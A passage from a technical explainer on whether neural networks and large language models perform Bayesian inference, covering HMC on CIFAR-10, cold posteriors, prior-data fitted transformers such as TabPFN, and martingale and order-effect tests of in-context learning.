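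Each step used the whole training set of 40,960 small photographs in ten categories, taken from the CIFAR-10 collection. A single sample took about 70,000 steps. The researchers ran the calculation on 512 of Google's specialized processors and kept 720 samples from three separate runs, or chains. The total computation equaled more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

They compared HMC with methods that need less compute, using two measures. Agreement is the percentage of images for which two methods choose the same label. Distance is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two methods' probabilities for the ten labels, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows roughly how close to HMC we could expect another method to get.

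| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from HMC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| SGD with added sampling noise | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
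| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |

On normal images, averaging over the posterior with HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and far more accurate than a single network. The single network was also very overconfident, while HMC's average tended to be slightly underconfident. HMC also performed best on the film reviews. The ensemble was closer to HMC than variational inference was, although many researchers had regarded variational inference as the more Bayesian method.

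The results also qualify the claim that SGD is almost a Bayesian sampler. An ensemble of 50 SGD networks was reasonably close to the posterior average, but its distance from HMC was more than 1.5 times the distance between HMC chains. On corrupted images, its distance from HMC nearly doubled, so the approximation was worse on unfamiliar inputs, where accuracy would matter most for a guardrail.

HMC is only the best available estimate of the posterior. The chains made very similar predictions for most test images, but the distributions of some weights clearly differed between chains. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this the largest HMC experiment on neural networks and notes that other researchers have questioned whether the chains fully explored the posterior.

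### Failure on unfamiliar inputs

The corrupted images had added noise, blur and similar defects. HMC had the lowest accuracy of the methods in the table on these images, although people often recommend Bayesian methods for this kind of change. At high levels of corruption, even a single SGD network did better than HMC.

The most likely explanation is that the training data contain no information about some weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior. For example, if a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, its weight never affects the output on those images. HMC will sample that weight at random from the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, which corresponds to the same prior, will shrink it to zero, because zero is the prior's most probable value.

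This makes no difference until the pixel is no longer black. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the prior on each weight had a variance of 0.2. If noise sets 100 such pixels to 1, the input to a first-layer neuron changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 4.5. In the network with zero weights, the input does not change. Few pixels are black in every photograph, but neighboring pixels usually have similar values, so the training data barely constrain weights that respond only to fine-grained noise.

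In a linear classifier with two labels, these random changes would average out and only reduce its confidence. But in a deep network, later layers process the disturbed signals nonlinearly, so the errors may not cancel.

The other results fit this account. Individual HMC samples were less robust to many kinds of noise than individual SGD networks. Among samplers that need less compute than HMC, those designed to follow the posterior more closely tended to lose more accuracy on corrupted images. Sharpening the posterior, which also narrows the distribution of weights that the data don't constrain, made HMC much more robust.

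Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could identify images from a different collection than the training images. They measured how often a random unfamiliar image got lower confidence than a random familiar one. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, this happened slightly more often with HMC (88 per cent) than with the ensemble (85 per cent), but a method designed for the purpose reached 99 per cent.

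The inference followed Bayes' rule, so the prior is probably at fault. It assumed independent random weights for convenience, and nobody had evidence that unseen patterns of pixels should change an image's category.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues had reported a more basic problem in 2020. In their experiments, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single SGD network, even on familiar data. They got better results by sharpening the posterior:

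cold posterior ∝ (prior × likelihood)^(1/T), with the temperature T below 1

A temperature of 1 gives Bayes' rule. Lower temperatures concentrate the weight on the most probable theories, and as the temperature approaches zero, only the most probable one is left. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend the opposite under misspecification, tempering the posterior so that the data have less influence. In the button example, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the predicted risk of a fourth press from 0.10 to about 0.01. If good performance required cold posteriors, that would be a serious objection to relying on Bayesian averaging for caution.

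One proposed cause is data augmentation, the common practice of training image networks on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each picture. The copies contain extra information, but the usual likelihood counts each picture only once, so it may give the data too little influence. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code without augmentation, and the effect disappeared. On film reviews, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried.

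Wenzel and colleagues suggested that the usual Gaussian priors on the weights were inadequate. Izmailov and colleagues found little support for this when the test data resembled the training data. On film reviews, accuracy was 86.6 per cent with a Gaussian prior, 86.3 per cent with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9 per cent with a logistic prior, which makes large weights more likely. The failure on corrupted images shows that a prior can look adequate in such tests and still be unsuitable for unfamiliar inputs.

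Cold posteriors remain in use because they make sampling easier. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) describes a sampler that targets a cold posterior to keep its population of networks diverse, even though this means it no longer samples from the true posterior.

### Do better approximations make better ensembles?

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, describe an ensemble as a crude approximation of the posterior, made of equally weighted spikes at different peaks of the true posterior. Ignoring the width of these peaks can make epistemic uncertainty look much too small, so Hoffmann and Elster replace each spike with a bell curve. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) proposes a small change to ensemble training that makes ensembles converge to the posterior.

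Jordahn and colleagues tested three ways of adding width to the spikes, using two image collections, film reviews and the energies of molecules. For each task and architecture, they trained 30 networks and combined them into ensembles of up to 20. Adding width improved the log loss of single networks in nearly every case, but ensembles of 10 or more usually did better with plain spikes. Shrinking the widths almost always improved the larger ensembles.

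Ensembles that also averaged over weights near each member's solution were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they usually predicted worse on familiar ones. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that their approximations may have been too crude, since two of the three methods modeled uncertainty only in the network's last layer. The prior on the weights may also have been poor. Their results therefore don't show that an exact posterior average would predict worse than an ensemble. HMC did better than an ensemble on normal images.

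These comparisons are hard to extend to large language models. Jordahn and colleagues used a small language model for the film reviews and trained it without the usual pretraining on a large body of text, because repeating that for every member would have taken too much computation. Starting all the members from one pretrained model would take much less, but they would share that model's mistakes. Mingard and colleagues studied networks that fit every training label, whereas a language model can't predict every next word in its training text with certainty.

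Averaging more networks or sampling the posterior better won't help if nearly all the posterior probability is on networks that make the same mistake. Suppose inspectors attach a red tag to every cracked valve before photographing it. A network can fit the photographs by detecting either cracks or tags. If tags are much simpler for its architecture to detect, random weights will produce tag detectors far more often than crack detectors, and the exact posterior average will assign a high probability that a cracked valve without a tag is sound. A prior over explanations in ordinary language might do better, because "the valve is cracked" and "the valve has a tag" are about equally short.

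## Do transformers learn to compute the posterior predictive from examples in their input?

A red tag that always accompanies a crack misleads a network because the network has to settle once, in its weights, whether to rely on the tag or the crack. A network can also keep its weights fixed and weigh the possible explanations again for each input, as the one trained on the records of 10,000 buttons would. Most research on this uses transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention layers let the calculation at one position in the input use information from other positions, so its answer to a new question can depend on earlier examples in the input.

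### Why the lowest loss gives the average

Suppose each training sequence starts with a task t, drawn at random from some distribution. The task generates a few examples C, then a question x with an answer y. The network sees C and x and outputs a probability q(y | x, C) for each possible answer. Its expected log loss over all tasks, examples and questions splits into two terms, as in Aitchison's proof:

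E[ −log q(y | x, C) ] = E[ entropy of P(· | x, C) ] + E[ KL( P(· | x, C) ‖ q(· | x, C) ) ]

Only the second term depends on the network, so the loss is lowest when q equals P(y | x, C) for every input that training can produce. If the questions carry no information about the task, P(y | x, C) is the posterior predictive whose prior is the distribution of training tasks.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proves the result in this form. Müller and colleagues add that the best network matches the posterior predictive exactly only if some setting of the network's weights can produce it. The proof doesn't show that a given architecture has such a setting, or that training will find it.

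Because the second term is an average, it can also be small when the network makes large errors on rare inputs. If one sequence in a million contains a particular warning sign, an error of 5 nats on each such sequence adds only 0.000005 nats to the expected loss.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) defines a predictor's "Bayes gap" as the difference between its loss and the lowest possible loss. Sensitivity to the order of the examples can cause such a gap. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order, the posterior predictive does not depend on their order either. But most transformers receive information about position, and shuffling the examples can change their answers.

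### Can a transformer represent the answer?

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) show in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* that a transformer can represent the posterior predictive for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over curves under which the heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The posterior predictive is then also normal, and finding its mean and variance requires solving a system of linear equations. Kang and colleagues choose weights by hand so that each attention layer carries out one step of a standard method for solving such systems.

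Take a single measurement that reads 1, where the true height has a prior variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The posterior mean is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Starting from an estimate u = 0, each layer computes

new u = u + η × ( (1 − u) − 0.25u )

With a step size η of 0.5, successive layers give 0.5, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.78. Every layer multiplies the remaining error by 0.375, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The same layers calculate the variance in parallel, and a small network at the end converts the two numbers into probabilities for a row of narrow bins.

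Constructing weights by hand proves only that suitable weights exist. But in simulations, Kang and colleagues found that trained transformers also came closer to the exact answer when they had more layers and finer bins.

### Tests where the exact answer is known

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on problems with known posteriors and too many possible tasks to memorize.

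In the first problem, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto 20 symbols, drawn from 20! (about 2.4 × 10^18) possibilities. The network receives pairs from the mapping one at a time and must predict each symbol's partner. After 17 different pairs, three partners remain, and the Bayesian answer gives each a probability of one third. For symbols that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, the predictions of a transformer with 2.67 million weights differed from the exact answer by an average KL divergence of 0.00082 nats. For repeated symbols, whose partners had already appeared, the divergence was below 0.000001.

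The correct average over all 20! mappings can be computed without weighing each one separately, by ruling out the partners already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest.

The second problem requires more calculation. A system moves at random between five hidden states and at each step emits one of five symbols, with probabilities that depend on its state. A pump that is either sound or faulty gives a simpler example of the Bayesian calculation. The pump is sound with probability 0.9, and the chance of an alarm in a given hour is 0.1 if it is sound and 0.6 if it is faulty. After one alarm, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the pump is sound to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.06), or 0.6. If a sound pump has a 5 per cent chance of becoming faulty before the next hour and a faulty one stays faulty, the probability falls again to 0.57. The network has to repeat both steps at every observation.

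Each sequence began with new tables of probabilities, so the network was given the rules and only had to infer the hidden state. A transformer with 2.68 million weights had an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats from the exact answer over 20 observations. Renaming the hidden states made almost no difference, which suggests the network had not attached fixed meanings to the labels.

Agarwal and colleagues also report average total variation distances of 0.027 for the mappings and 0.018 for the hidden states. These are too large to be consistent with the KL divergences, because total variation distance can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.020 for the mappings and 0.007 for the hidden states. Either some of the figures are wrong or the averages cover different cases. Even with the larger distances, the predicted probabilities would be within about three percentage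 points of the exact ones on average.

The transformers also did well on sequences longer than those in training, though with larger errors. The average error in the entropy of the prediction was 0.000075 bits over 20 observations, the training length, and rose to 0.0125 bits over 30 observations and 0.029 bits over 50. The error grew smoothly, with no jump after the twentieth observation, so the network had probably learned a step that it could repeat. A version trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits over 50 observations.

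Agarwal and colleagues then compared four architectures. Mamba and the older LSTM process a sequence step by step and carry forward a fixed-size summary. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, has neither attention nor such a summary and receives the whole context at once. The comparison includes a third problem, in which the network receives pairs of symbols and must later recall the partner of a given symbol.

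| Architecture | Mappings: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recall: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance level |

All four architectures were trained on the same kind of loss, and the proof shows that the same answer is best for all of them, so the differences come from what each could represent or learn. Training details also matter, since the transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits on hidden states, more than 600 times that of the specially tuned transformer of nearly the same size. Agarwal and colleagues caution that better starting weights or a wider search of training settings might narrow the gaps between architectures.

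Continuous quantities were harder. On a regression problem with three unknown coefficients and six examples, a transformer with 857,000 weights had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats, about 300 times the divergence for hidden states. An MLP of similar size had a divergence of 0.22 nats.

Agarwal and colleagues claim that a network's input-output function matches the posterior predictive over hidden task variables, in problems where evidence can be taken in one piece at a time. They explicitly don't claim a posterior over the network's weights. They also exclude "general Bayesian model selection", which is closer to what Scientist AI would need to compare rival theories of the world.

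### Networks trained on a chosen prior

Müller and colleagues turned the proof into a practical method. To get Bayesian predictions under a particular prior, a user writes a program that draws tasks from the prior and generates a dataset from each one. The user then hides one answer in each dataset and trains a transformer to predict it. The result is called a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. Given a real dataset and a question, the trained network answers in one pass. This is amortised inference, with whole datasets as the queries. Their transformer gets no position information, so the order of the examples can't affect its answer.

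The method only needs a prior that a computer can sample from, whereas MCMC has to calculate the prior times the likelihood of each theory it visits. For Gaussian processes with fixed settings, where the posterior predictive can be calculated exactly, the network's averages and error bars were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. The match improved with more training datasets and remained close on datasets of up to 2,000 examples.

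Müller and colleagues then put a prior on the settings too, so the posterior predictive no longer has an exact formula. The network had a lower log loss than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times as fast as the first, which fits a single best group of settings, and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as the second, MCMC. These comparisons exclude training time, so the network saves time overall only if people use it many times.

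The best-known descendants are the TabPFN models, which predict missing entries in tables such as medical records or sales data. Prior Labs released *TabPFN-2.5* in November 2025. It accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and on a standard benchmark it outperformed every other model available at the time that predicts in a single pass. *TabPFN-3* followed in May 2026 and *TabPFN-3.5* in September. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers reported markedly better accuracy after increasing the number of attention layers from 12 in the second version to 18 or 24 in later ones. This fits the view that each layer performs a step of a longer calculation.

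Benchmark results are weaker evidence of Bayesian inference than the tests on Gaussian processes. Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive for priors as complicated as TabPFN's, so a good score may reflect a well-chosen prior, an accurate approximation, or errors that happen to help.

A PFN also returns only the average, which can hide a disagreement between theories. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce samples from the posterior itself. They tested three families of statistical models on 50 synthetic and 17 real datasets and compared the samples with those from HMC, or with the exact posterior where a formula exists. They then used a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart, where a score of 0.5 means it did no better than guessing and 1 means it separated them perfectly.

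| Statistical model | Transformer, synthetic data | Best variational method, synthetic data | Transformer, real data | Best variational method, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models, which extend ordinary regression | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures, which divide data into clusters | 0.825 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

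The transformers did better than the variational methods in every row, but the classifier could still often recognize their samples, especially for clusters. Cluster models have posteriors with several separate peaks, because swapping the names of two clusters leaves the fit unchanged. In one plotted example, the variational methods concentrated on one of the two peaks, while the transformer covered both. On another measure of distance, some variational methods were closer to HMC on the real data for the first two families. With 20 or 50 unknown quantities, the transformers did about as well as the other methods. Reuter and colleagues had to train a separate network for each version of each model.

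### Can one prior serve for many problems?

A PFN works well on real data only if its training prior suits that data, and the user may not know which prior does. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Universal priors* that a single training prior is enough for one class of problems.

Suppose a city has accident counts for 500 road junctions. Each junction has its own underlying accident rate, and its count varies around that rate by chance. A junction with no accidents is probably not perfectly safe. The best estimate of its rate depends on how rates vary across the city. That variation is unknown, but the counts from the other 499 junctions provide evidence about it.

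Cannella and colleagues generate training data by inventing such cities. For each one, they pick a few possible rates at random between zero and some maximum, give them random weights, and draw the junctions from that mixture. They then compare estimates from the exact Bayesian average under this prior with a benchmark, the estimates of someone who knows the true distribution of rates. Whatever that distribution, the Bayesian average's expected excess squared error over the benchmark shrinks roughly as 1/n for n junctions, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method could do much better.

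The result holds because the prior is "thick", meaning that it puts enough weight close to every possible distribution of rates. The prior need not include the true distribution itself, as long as it gives enough weight to similar ones. As evidence accumulates, the posterior contracts around the truth. But the proof assumes that all rates lie below the known maximum, and it applies to the exact average. For a trained network, the current theory requires the number of training datasets to grow faster than any fixed power of n.

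A transformer trained on synthetic datasets of 512 counts each made better estimates than a strong classical method on two other families of distributions. Its estimates improved further on inputs longer than 512 counts, but the improvement could level off.

Cannella and colleagues explain this by the way attention works. In a transformer without information about position, attention takes weighted averages over the input, so the output depends on the proportions of the different values and not on how many observations there are. Duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the output. A network trained on n observations and given a larger number of observations, m, therefore behaves as though it had raised the likelihood to the power n/m. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend the same tempering for misspecified models, although here it is unintended.

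The coin from earlier sections shows the effect. With equal priors on a fair coin and an unknown bias, the averaged probability of another head was 0.80 after nine heads in ten tosses. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, it should be 0.89. An idealized network of this kind, trained only on sequences of ten tosses, would still answer 0.80, because the proportion of heads is the same and the network would treat any number of tosses as ten.

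To check this, Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on priors with only a few distributions, for which they could compute the exact answer. The networks came close to this answer at the training length. On longer inputs, their outputs were closest to a tempered posterior with a power of about n/m, as predicted.

Dividing by the number of examples also keeps the steps from growing as examples are added, as they would if attention summed contributions instead of averaging them. In the calculation with a single measurement, a step size of 0.5 works well. With ten measurements at the same point and no averaging, the same step size would multiply the error by about four at every layer. Kang and colleagues found that networks without this normalization failed outside the range of dataset sizes used in training, while those with it remained stable. The normalized networks' errors still grew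 with the size of the dataset, but extra layers helped.

### When networks depart from their training prior

So far, the training program could generate unlimited new tasks. Real training data contain a finite set of tasks, and the proof then implies that the network with the lowest loss should assign zero probability to any other task. Given a new task, it could assign almost all of its probability to a wrong one, like the forecaster who considered only two biased coins.

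*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests whether transformers learn to compute the posterior predictive from examples in their input. Each task was a set of eight regression coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. A network saw up to 16 noisy examples of a task and predicted the next value. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training and compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. The first averages over only the training tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the examples. The second is ridge regression, which uses the full normal distribution as its prior and so works as well on new tasks as on training tasks.

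With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks matched the first predictor, the average over the training tasks. They did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, the networks moved toward ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With fewer tasks, it brought the network closer to the average over the training tasks, and with more tasks, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the network could have had a lower training loss.

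Raventós and colleagues call this behavior non-Bayesian because the networks departed from the best answer under their training distribution. This departure let them solve new tasks. Imprecise memory of the training tasks did not seem to explain it. A version of the first predictor that replaced each training task with a spread of nearby tasks, with the best possible width, still did worse on new tasks than the transformer.

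The threshold depended on the network and its training. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and a stronger penalty on large weights also lowered the threshold. Training the smaller transformer for four times as long did not change its threshold. When the researchers raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

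Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They call the predictor that knows only the training tasks "memorizing" and the one with the broad prior "generalizing". Both are Bayesian, with different priors. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task, so it takes much longer to describe. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as Bayesian inference between the two:

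log odds of memorizing over generalizing = c × N^(1−a) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants a and c describe how quickly evidence accumulates, and a third constant sets how the penalty depends on description length. The model's prediction is an average of the two predictors' predictions, weighted by these odds.

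Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalizes. Later, the advantage in loss can outweigh the penalty, and the network loses its ability to solve new tasks. If a is 0.5, doubling the penalty delays the switch by a factor of four. With more tasks, the penalty grows and the advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch may come too late to observe.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to transformers trained on regression, on classification, and on guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn. The fitted formula predicted the networks' outputs well, including at numbers of tasks and stages of training left out of the fit. For regression, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variation on average. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward memorizing. This contradicts the claim by Raventós and colleagues that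 such networks only move closer to the generalizing answer, and suggests that their threshold may partly reflect how long they trained their networks. Wider networks memorized more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller.

Both papers describe much the same behavior, and whether to call it Bayesian depends on the choice of prior. If researchers can choose the prior after seeing what a network does, calling the network Bayesian rules out few behaviors. The account by Wurgaft and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it makes predictions that could have failed. But it covers settings where two predictors explain nearly all of the network's behavior, it measures complexity by how far standard software can compress each predictor, and its quantitative tests use sequences from the training tasks. Someone who relies on a network's risk estimates would most want to know how it behaves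 on new tasks.

The records of the 10,000 buttons contain only three kinds of button, so a network could easily learn the mix. If they contained thousands of kinds, the network might use a simpler prior instead of the true mix, even though it fits slightly worse. That could help with a kind of button the network had never seen, but the frequencies in the records would no longer determine its estimate of the risk.

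### Tasks outside the training prior

Suppose the button records covered only types A and B because nobody had ever built a button of type C. A perfectly trained network would output a risk of 0.034, the same as the GFlowNet that never found theory C. But for this network, that figure is the exact posterior predictive under the training prior, so more training on the same records would only bring a network closer to it.

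A different failure occurs when the input could never have appeared in training. Suppose the records included only theories A and C, which both rule out harm on the first press, and a button then does harm on its first press. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the posterior predictive is undefined, and training never penalized a bad answer to this input. The output then depends on how the network extends the patterns it learned, and it could confidently predict that the next press is safe.

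Inputs that are rare in training fall between these cases, because the network has a correct answer to match but errors on these inputs add little to the training loss. Reuter and colleagues found that their model's posterior samples stayed fairly accurate when test data differed slightly from the training distribution and got steadily worse as the difference grew. Kang and colleagues compared a PFN with a Gaussian process on house prices in Sacramento. The two agreed closely across most of the map but diverged in areas with no sales nearby, where a buyer would most need a reliable estimate of the uncertainty.

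A broader prior is the natural remedy. Prior Labs got better benchmark results by fine-tuning TabPFN-2.5 on real tables, which suggests that its invented tables had missed something. Cannella and colleagues could prove that their prior for accident rates left nothing out, because every possibility was a distribution of numbers below a known maximum. Nobody has a comparable description of all the ways a new drug or an autonomous AI system could cause harm, and a program can't generate training examples of a danger that its prior leaves out.

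## Are the predictions of large language models Bayesian?

The transformers in the previous section learned from tasks that a program drew from a known prior, so researchers could compare their answers with the exact ones. Large language models learn from text that people wrote for other purposes, and nobody knows what prior that text corresponds to. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues nevertheless proposed that in-context learning in these models is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, as *Everything Is Prediction* describes it, every document comes from a hidden concept, such as a topic, style or task. A perfect predictor of text would then average over the concepts, as a Bayesian in-context learner averages over tasks. For example, a few worked translations in the input would shift most of the weight to the concept "translate from French", and the next output would be a translation.

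Stated this loosely, the hypothesis cannot be refuted. Any rule that gives probabilities for the next word also gives a probability to every whole text, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive word. A Bayesian forecaster who was certain of that distribution from the start would make the same predictions. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a further assumption about the data, and most researchers have used data whose order carries no information.

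### De Finetti's theorem

Tosses of a single coin are exchangeable, and so are the results of patients in a drug trial. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable must predict as though there were a hidden probability θ with some prior π. The probability of a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads is then

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) π(θ) dθ

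If the order of a million tosses carries no information, then all sequences with the same total number of heads are equally likely. The first ten tosses are therefore like ten balls drawn at random from an urn of a million, each marked heads or tails. Removing ten balls hardly changes the contents, so the draws are practically independent, and the probability of heads on each is the share of heads in the urn. The forecaster's uncertainty about that share is the prior. The approximation becomes exact as the number of tosses goes to infinity.

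It is easier to show that a model isn't Bayesian than to show that it is. A Bayesian who thinks a coin has a fixed bias gives the same forecast whatever order the tosses came in, because the forecast depends only on how many heads and tails came up. If shuffling the examples changes a model's prediction, the model isn't doing Bayesian inference about a fixed hidden quantity.

### A test with imaginary tosses

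Ten examples can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so checking them all is impractical. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) instead tests the martingale property, a weaker condition that follows from exchangeability.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10. With a uniform prior on its bias, the probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 2/3. Now imagine one more toss. If it is heads, the probability for the toss after that rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 8/13. The average, weighted by how likely each result is, is

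2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

The forecast has not moved, because imagining a toss provides no evidence about the coin. Suppose a language model also starts at 2/3, but goes to 0.75 after an imagined head and 0.60 after an imagined tail. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, its average forecast is 0.70, so it has drifted without new data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

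The drift would matter to a drug company that had results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and used a language model to fill in the rest. The predicted result for a patient could depend on whether the model generated it first or last.

Passing the test doesn't make a forecaster Bayesian. Suppose someone always moves their estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest result. An estimate of 2/3 becomes 0.70 after heads and 0.60 after tails, and the weighted average is still 2/3. But recent tosses count for more than old ones, so the forecast depends on their order.

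### What the first tests found

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are now old. They had the models continue a dataset many times and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference.

In the first experiment, the models saw 50 yes-or-no results, with a true probability of yes of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Over the next 25 generated results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 generated results, departures were more common. In the second experiment, the models saw numbers drawn from a bell curve. Given 100 numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted over the next 50, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian reference in other settings. The third experiment described in words whether each patient had a certain symptom and whether they had a certain disease,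 and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed it.

Failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than failures over short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a lapse at each step has a 22 per cent chance of at least one lapse within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrinks at the Bayesian rate as data accumulate. The more uncertain a model is about a coin's bias, the more the share of heads varies between its continuations. In their set-up, where the continuations were half as long as the data, a Bayesian model's spread should halve when the amount of data quadruples. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

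Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in large language models is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference about a fixed hidden quantity, but the tests don't measure how much worse the predictions are as a result.

### What does an order effect cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much a model's dependence on the order of its examples adds to its log loss. They proved that the model's KL divergence from the Bayesian answer, averaged over different orders of the same examples, is the sum of two parts. One is the divergence that would remain if we averaged the model's predictions over the orders. The other is the extra divergence from using a single order.

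Suppose the right probability is 2/3, and a model gives 0.60 with the examples in one order and 0.73 in another. Each answer raises the expected log loss by about 0.01 nats, and averaging the two would remove nearly all of that increase. The difference of 13 percentage points therefore has little effect on the log loss. But if a guardrail used these answers as estimates of the probability of harm and blocked actions above 0.65, the order of the examples would determine whether the action went ahead.

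Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on random binary symbols. They mixed 1 per cent of a uniform guess into the models' predictions before measuring the log loss. After 256 symbols, the models' loss was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per symbol higher than that of exact Bayesian predictions. Bayesian and maximum likelihood predictions are nearly identical with that much data, so we can't tell from this result which of them the models resemble. The comparison after a few examples is more informative, because maximum likelihood gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet, whereas the models kept some probability for unseen symbols, as a Bayesian would.

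Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to position encoding, the information a transformer receives about each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, although the log loss rose slightly. In a task where the first example did matter, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Small transformers they trained from scratch showed order effects with any of four common position encodings, but none without position encoding.

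On 1,200 exam questions, averaging a model's predictions over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered the log loss by only 0.002 nats. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order. Averaging helped more when models answered questions from a set of passages in arbitrary order, lowering the log loss by about 0.10 nats per token for a Qwen model and 0.01 for a Llama model.

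### Biased starting points and forgotten tosses

A model could update correctly and still predict badly because it started from a poor prior. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models' predictions of coin tosses. All the models tested favored heads before seeing any tosses. Telling a model that the coin was biased often made little difference, and models without instruction training generally kept the probability of heads between 60 and 80 per cent whatever the prompt said about the coin. Showing the models example tosses worked better. Three tosses brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, though even 100 did not eliminate the error.

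Gupta and colleagues then gave the models 100 tosses from a coin whose probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. The models' predictions roughly followed Bayesian updating, but a version that gave older tosses less weight fitted them much better. If each toss's weight is multiplied by 0.9 with every new toss, for example, a toss from 20 steps ago counts 12 per cent as much as the latest one, and all past tosses together never count for more than ten tosses at full weight.

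A forecaster who discounts in this way passes the martingale test but gives different answers when the tosses come in a different order. This may be reasonable, because a Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also rely more on recent tosses, and in this experiment the coin did change. A list of results in a prompt may also come from a process that changed along the way. Some order effects could therefore come from a prior that allows for change, but the tests by Falck and colleagues would count them as departures from Bayesian inference.

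In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished coins with different biases more clearly, but their estimates were often too close to 0 or 1. Discounting old tosses doesn't explain this overshoot, because it would make the estimates noisier but would not push them toward the extremes on average.

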